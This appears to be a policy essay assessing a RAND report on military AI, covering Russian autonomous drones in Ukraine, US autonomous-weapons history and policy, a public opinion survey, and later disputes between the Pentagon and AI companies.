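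Russia did have an argument, which it presented at the CCW talks in 2018. It said that nobody had defined autonomous weapons well enough to ban them and that the law of armed conflict already regulated them. It added that AI could make weapons more precise and so spare civilians. These are serious points, and China's five features show how badly a definition can turn out. Russia could also say that it had joined the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, while the United States had not. (Morgan and colleagues still judged the American review process far more transparent than Russia's.)

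Russia accepted that a "due level of human control" over autonomous weapons was necessary, but wanted each state to decide what that meant, and suggested that algorithms written by humans were enough. This standard is weak because practically every autonomous weapon runs on software written by humans and would therefore meet it. National legal reviews do not solve this problem, because no international body checks them.

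Morgan and colleagues expected fear to weaken any limits Russia placed on autonomous weapons, arguing that people who feel threatened accept more risk and more autonomy in weapons. They described Moscow's wariness of NATO as "approaching paranoia". They found it hard to imagine the army's high command letting subordinate units use fully autonomous weapons where a mistake could escalate a conflict. But they thought those concerns would probably vanish if Moscow saw a threat to its existence, at home or in neighboring countries. Russia might also compensate for inferior technology by using it more ruthlessly.

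### Self-targeting drones in Ukraine

For most of the war in Ukraine, people chose the targets. In June 2025, Russia and Ukraine were still racing to develop AI drones that would rely less on human operators, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025).

The AI that Russia uses most is simple. The Molniya is a small foam and plywood aircraft that originally cost about $300. An operator locks it onto a target, and if jamming cuts the link, the drone uses its camera to follow the target and continue the attack. According to Bondar, it tracks contrast and movement without recognizing the object. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a similar weapon that costs around $50,000.

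Ukraine intercepted examples of another drone, the V2U, in October and November 2025. They had no modem or other link to an operator, but they carried an Nvidia computer that could run image-recognition software. Bondar concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

On July 6, 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly there and choose its exact target, most likely a propane tank. The drone hit a wall instead. Ukrainian officials said they could read from its unencrypted computer which kinds of objects it had been trained to attack.

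According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the about six in the group was transmitting. The reporters photographed Nvidia computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence that Russia is testing such drones is therefore strong, but the account of this strike depends mainly on Ukrainian officials and experts.

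Experts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) believe these were the first deaths that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. But a person had chosen to attack a gas station in a city, and local air-defense officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming at civilian objects in these tests. A human pilot with the same orders might have killed the same people, so the strike is weak evidence about whether machines can tell civilians from soldiers. It does show how weak Russia's 2018 standard of control is, since under that standard the people who wrote the drone's software were in control when it hit the wall.

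The high command has thus accepted weapons that nobody can call back, as Morgan and colleagues thought it might in a war it regarded as existential. Bondar attributes the shift to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses, so fear may not be the main reason. Ukraine faces similar pressures and is testing self-targeting drones in Crimea. A drone with a few kilograms of explosive also poses little of the escalation risk that RAND had in mind.

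Larger weapons may be next. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation from November 2026, cites intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. Choosing the target is the new capability, since American Tomahawk missiles already steered by camera images in the 1980s.

### The forecasts for 2025

Russian planners wanted 30 percent of military equipment to be robotic by 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether they succeeded, because it is unclear what counts as equipment or as robotic. According to CSIS, a colonel in Russia's new Unmanned Systems Forces told an interviewer that drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. This is an official's claim and measures missions rather than equipment, but if it is even roughly right, unmanned weapons have become more important than the target implied.

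They are mostly cheap aircraft, though, not robot tanks like the Uran-9. Ukraine has meanwhile made striking progress with ground robots. In The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the Ukrainian president says ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026.

Bylina was due in every brigade by 2025. No public source confirms that it reached them all, and Russia's trouble with its other command systems is a reason for doubt.

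Morgan and colleagues wrote that Russian swarms were much further off than American and Chinese ones, and the evidence since then is ambiguous. Bondar describes groups of six or seven V2U drones that scatter and regroup when one is shot down, and suggests that they recognize each other by wing markings, but cautions that this is an inference. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* credits the V2U with coordinating dozens of drones, which goes well beyond Bondar's evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar interprets this as a group decision, but V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

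### Cheap AI, in and out of the gray zone

RAND's experts were sure that Russia would use fake videos, and one suggested that bots could replace the paid staff of its "troll factory" in St. Petersburg. Both predictions have held up fairly well. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a television station's website that showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, and he quickly rebutted it. In July 2024 the US Justice Department acted against nearly 1,000 social media accounts that used AI to pose as real people, which it attributed to an employee of the state broadcaster RT and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service. T2COM (2025), a paper from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command, also reports that Russian networks use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, away from the battlefield. The effect of such campaigns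 is harder to establish.

AI turned out to matter most to Russia in open war rather than in the gray zone. Morgan and colleagues were right that cheap AI would help Russia get around its lack of money, but their examples were bots and fake videos, and they thought combat robots might become unaffordable. In fact, civilian engineers and volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages, the state paid to mass-produce them, and the computer that chooses a target costs a few hundred dollars. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) argues that Russia is becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war, even though it lags in the most advanced models and the invasion drove away technical talent. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues more broadly that scarcity pushes America's adversaries toward deadlier uses of AI.

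Scarcity is still a handicap for Russia. T2COM called Russia's deployment of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient", with mixed results. Russia also depends on foreign companies for the crucial component, processors. American companies made 57 percent of the processors that Bondar counted among AI-related components recovered from Russian drones. Nvidia does not sell its minicomputers in Russia, so Russia gets them through resellers.

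## The United States: caution, public opinion and the report's advice

The United States had a weapon that could search for its own targets decades before Russia had its V2U drone, but withdrew it. Morgan and colleagues found that American engineers had worked on military autonomy since the Cold War, but that the armed forces kept few autonomous weapons in service. The Air Force wanted to know whether ethical restraint would be a disadvantage, so it matters how much of this caution came from ethical concerns.

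### Weapons built early and fielded rarely

The autonomous weapons that lasted were mostly defensive. In 1978 the Navy approved production of Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, and in 1983 it introduced Aegis. Both can fire without waiting for approval.

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile was an offensive weapon that could fly to a patch of sea, search for ships and strike what it found, without anyone being able to intervene. The Navy never used it that way in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s, fearing that it would hit the wrong ship. HARM, a missile that homes in on radar, has long been used in combat, generally against targets its operators identified before launch.

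Morgan and colleagues gave two reasons for this pattern. Speed matters less to an attacker, who chooses the time and place, than to a crew under fire. People also hold attackers to a higher moral standard because an attacker can call off a strike that endangers civilians.

Accidents made commanders even warier. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a radar decoy, against a suspected Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on a nearby American ship fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds, but nobody was hurt. During a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx on a Japanese ship shot down the American plane that was towing its practice target. The crew ejected safely.

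The worst cases came in Iraq in 2003. A US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. In another case, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy jet for an Iraqi missile, and the jet's pilot died. Morgan and colleagues attributed both incidents to automation bias.

In October 2023, Lushenko ran an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, varying the features of an AI system that would help with strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers trusted the system more when it served nonlethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. This fits RAND's picture of a cautious officer corps, although survey answers can't show what a Patriot crew would do with seconds to decide.

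Some of the restraint, though, was practical rather than ethical. The Navy's X-47B, an experimental combat drone, landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refueled in the air in 2015, but the Navy canceled it because of its cost and lack of stealth. The chapter's conclusion nevertheless lists autonomous combat aircraft among the weapons that US leaders held back because attacks must meet a higher moral standard.

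The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is another reason for doubt. Its maker advertised that it could select and attack ships without using GPS or contacting an operator, and the Air Force declared it ready for early use in December 2018, two months after RAND delivered its report. The Navy may have objected to the Tomahawk largely because it could not tell ships apart well enough.

### Project Maven

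By 2018 the Pentagon was putting most of its research effort into software. It had launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Within six months Maven's software was helping to process intelligence for the war against the Islamic State.

Google worked on the project, but its staff objected, and more than 4,000 employees reportedly signed a letter asking the company to promise never to build "warfare technology". In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The company did not rule out all military work, and had recently pitched its cloud services to special operations forces.

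Maven was the kind of software whose findings can lead to a strike, though it was not itself a weapon. Morgan and colleagues saw Google's withdrawal as a sign of distrust that could seriously harm the military, because private companies led the most innovative research.

### A survey of the American public

To find out whether ordinary Americans shared these worries, RAND surveyed them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants got 71 cents for a questionnaire of about ten minutes, in which they rated their agreement with 26 statements on a five-point scale.

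The report's summary gives about 2,500 participants, but its appendix lists 2,047 responses. The team discarded the fastest and slowest tenth, along with any that seemed carelessly filled in, and analyzed the remaining 1,586. The table shows the main results in percent and leaves out respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The US may use missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorization | 17 | 70 |
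| The same, close to civilians | 15 | 72 |
| It may use such missiles only with human authorization | about 70 | about 17 |
| It may attack enemy combatants with a swarm of armed autonomous drones | 45 | 33 |
| It may use autonomous weapons when losing to an enemy that has none in use | 40 | 36 |
| It may use them when losing to an enemy that is using them | 67 | 13 |
| It should work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons | 53 | 22 |
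| It may keep investing in military AI | 63 | 16 |
| It may use software to locate enemy targets | 87 | 6 |

Fake videos of foreign leaders in compromising situations were the least popular idea. More than 76 percent of respondents objected to them, a few points more than objected to unauthorized missile strikes near civilians. However, the statement about the videos did not mention AI, so people may have been objecting to the deception rather than to AI.

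Morgan and colleagues concluded that Americans become more willing to use autonomous weapons when their side is losing, and even more willing when the enemy uses them. Only the second conclusion is well supported. The survey's two statements about a losing battle differ only in whether the enemy is using autonomous weapons, and agreement rises from 40 to 67 percent when it is. To measure the effect of losing, the team compared the 40 percent with the 17 percent who accepted missiles "without human authorization", but the statement about losing does not contain those words. A statement about drone swarms also omits them, and 45 percent accepted it even though it did not mention losing. The wording may explain the whole gap between 17 and 40 percent.

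The sample overrepresented Democrats and college graduates. Democrats made up 44 percent of respondents, compared with 31 percent of the population, and 53 percent of respondents had a four-year degree, compared with 30 percent nationally. Only 6 percent were Hispanic, a third of the national share. Republicans were more accepting of autonomy, but weighting the parties by their national shares would have moved the average answer on a ban only from 3.51 to 3.48 on the five-point scale.

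Self-selection is harder to correct because people who answer surveys for 71 cents may differ from other people in ways that demographic data don't capture, including how comfortable they are with technology. The two-percentage-point margin of error that RAND gave for some answers does not account for this.

RAND's own figures also do not support the chapter's claim that people with military experience favored a ban more strongly than others. The two groups' averages in the appendix are almost identical, and the difference is not statistically significant.

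Earlier surveys make the broad findings more credible. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55 percent of 1,000 Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found in 2016 that support rose when people thought that other countries were developing such weapons or that US troops needed them for protection.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested the pattern abroad with a much larger survey. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. In every country, the least popular was a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain.

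The new survey described a "defense system", and RAND's respondents were also much more willing to accept autonomy in defense. The new result is therefore not evidence that opinion has softened since 2018, although it looks far more permissive than the 70 percent opposition RAND found.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that moral opposition to lethal autonomy predicted lower support only for lethal uses of military AI, especially the fully autonomous one. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. People who saw AI as risky were slightly *more* supportive, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it, though a single survey cannot establish the reason. If everyday experience of AI shapes these views, the Pentagon has limited power to change them by explaining its weapons policy.

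### Six recommendations and one rule

Morgan and colleagues addressed their first three recommendations to the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the other three to military leaders working with the State Department:

1. Organize, train and equip forces for a world in which military AI is prominent, and stay at the forefront of it.
2. Learn how to address the ethical concerns of technologists, companies and the public, including through regular surveys.
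3. Tell the public what the military does to reduce the risks, so as to avoid a backlash against "killer robots".
4. Follow the UN talks on autonomous weapons for clues to what other countries intend.
5. Cooperate with allies on technology and agree on compatible policies.
6. Explore confidence-building measures with China, Russia and others.

Confidence-building measures are steps, short of a treaty, that lower the risk of accidents and misunderstandings. RAND's examples include common standards for testing, shared practices for legal reviews of weapons, and political declarations. These measures suit software better than a ban does because they do not depend on inspecting a weapon's settings.

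The report's closing pages also recommend that, by default, a person approve each use of lethal force, but that some weapons be able to operate under supervision or with full autonomy when the situation requires it. If an enemy starts using fully autonomous weapons, US forces "should be able to match this escalation", within the law of war.

The rule requires every weapon to have an override that lets operators intervene promptly. But in RAND's terms, a weapon with a working override is supervised rather than fully autonomous, and a weapon that has lost its radio link may have no working override. The rule therefore either forbids full autonomy or fails to guarantee an override when the link is lost, which is when one is needed.

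Its trigger is an even bigger problem because, as Morgan and colleagues themselves had warned, an enemy's setting is hard to observe. A commander who must match it has to guess, and if the guess is wrong, the United States takes the step first while believing it came second. The enemy can make the same mistake, particularly if it knows that American weapons can switch modes. Public opinion would be a weak check, since two-thirds of RAND's respondents would accept autonomous weapons in a losing battle once told that the enemy was using them.

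The evidence sometimes arrives later, as it did with the V2U drones that had no modem. Wreckage could inform a decision made over weeks about a whole campaign, but it would come too late for a ship's captain facing incoming missiles.

A better trigger for autonomy would be the speed and number of attacks, which a captain can see. Aegis crews turn to the automatic mode when they face too many threats to manage, regardless of whether a person or a computer aimed the missiles. Whether the enemy's weapons are autonomous is a poor proxy for how fast or numerous the attacks are, and a slow autonomous weapon gives US forces no reason to remove their own people from the loop.

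### Does competing feed the race?

Morgan and colleagues argued that the United States has to compete in military AI because China and Russia are building it and American restraint would not stop them. The United States briefly had a monopoly on atomic weapons but has none on military AI, so holding back would "cede the field". A force without fast automated defenses could lose to one that attacks faster than people can respond.

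The report also contains most of the opposing argument. It warns of a "race to the bottom" in which governments field weapons before testing them properly. It also cites Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who expected the pursuit of military superiority to increase the risk of losing control of the technology. Chinese leaders see an American program meant as a precaution as a threat, and their response then becomes the reason for the next American program. The team found no specific weakness caused by ethical limits that an opponent could exploit in any of the three countries. That makes it harder to argue that restraint was already putting the United States at a disadvantage.

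RAND's central assumption is that a country can compete without hurrying, by combining rapid development with careful testing and legal review. This is plausible for ship defenses and image analysis, where the military has long experience and being slower can be fatal, but much less convincing for weapons that search for people to attack. RAND itself says that an attacker gains little from speed with such weapons, so the United States could wait for better tests, whatever China does.

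### What became of the advice

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Morgan and colleagues called it the most advanced public policy of its kind but found "appropriate" judgment somewhat vague. RAND's default is stricter than the directive, which has never required a person to approve each attack.

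The department revised the directive in January 2023 and did not adopt that default. It kept the standard of appropriate judgment, added its ethical principles for AI, and set up a working group to support the senior officials who must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised defenses of ships and bases remain exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The revised version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its agreement with the department.

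US policy was at first in line with RAND's advice on confidence-building. In February 2023 the Biden administration launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* that it asked states to build military AI with methods that their own defense personnel can audit. More than 50 countries eventually endorsed it, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, and this support also served RAND's goal of aligning policy with allies. China and Russia, the countries RAND most wanted to reach, did not endorse it. The declaration is not binding, and Morgan and colleagues had warned that such promises are "easily made and easily abandoned".

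China did accept one narrower commitment. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. (Grantland and colleagues mistakenly describe this as an agreement on autonomous weapons.) The agreement only partly addresses the gravest risk on RAND's list, because a human leader could still launch early if an AI system wrongly reported that the country's missiles were exposed.

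The Trump administration has put more weight on speed. Its "AI-first" defense strategy calls for AI in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign the document from an international summit on responsible military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. The administration has clearly given the report's first recommendation, to stay at the forefront, priority over the sixth.

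The department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center paid for a further survey of people's views on the ethics of military AI, and RAND drafted invitations that promised a public report. Morgan and colleagues had asked for something close to this in their second recommendation.

The Pentagon's relations with technology companies went from reluctance to large contracts and then to an open quarrel. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Their general-purpose language models can summarize intelligence, write code or help plan an operation. According to Grantland and colleagues, US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, although nobody has confirmed what it did.

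In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to run weapons without people. On weapons, the dispute was largely about who sets the limit, since RAND's default would also have had a person approve each attack. The department can drop a limit more easily if it exists only in department policy than if it is in a contract. But a military that depends on one company's terms lets that company set part of its policy. The distrust that Morgan and colleagues saw in the Maven affair persists, though it came from employees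 in 2018 and from company management in 2026.

Targeting software now does far more than label video. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI helped US forces select targets in Iran in 2026 and strike an unprecedented number of them in a short time, along with reports of civilian casualties. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not programs that suggest targets. RAND's default would still have been met as long as a person approved every strike, even if that person had little time to check the target.
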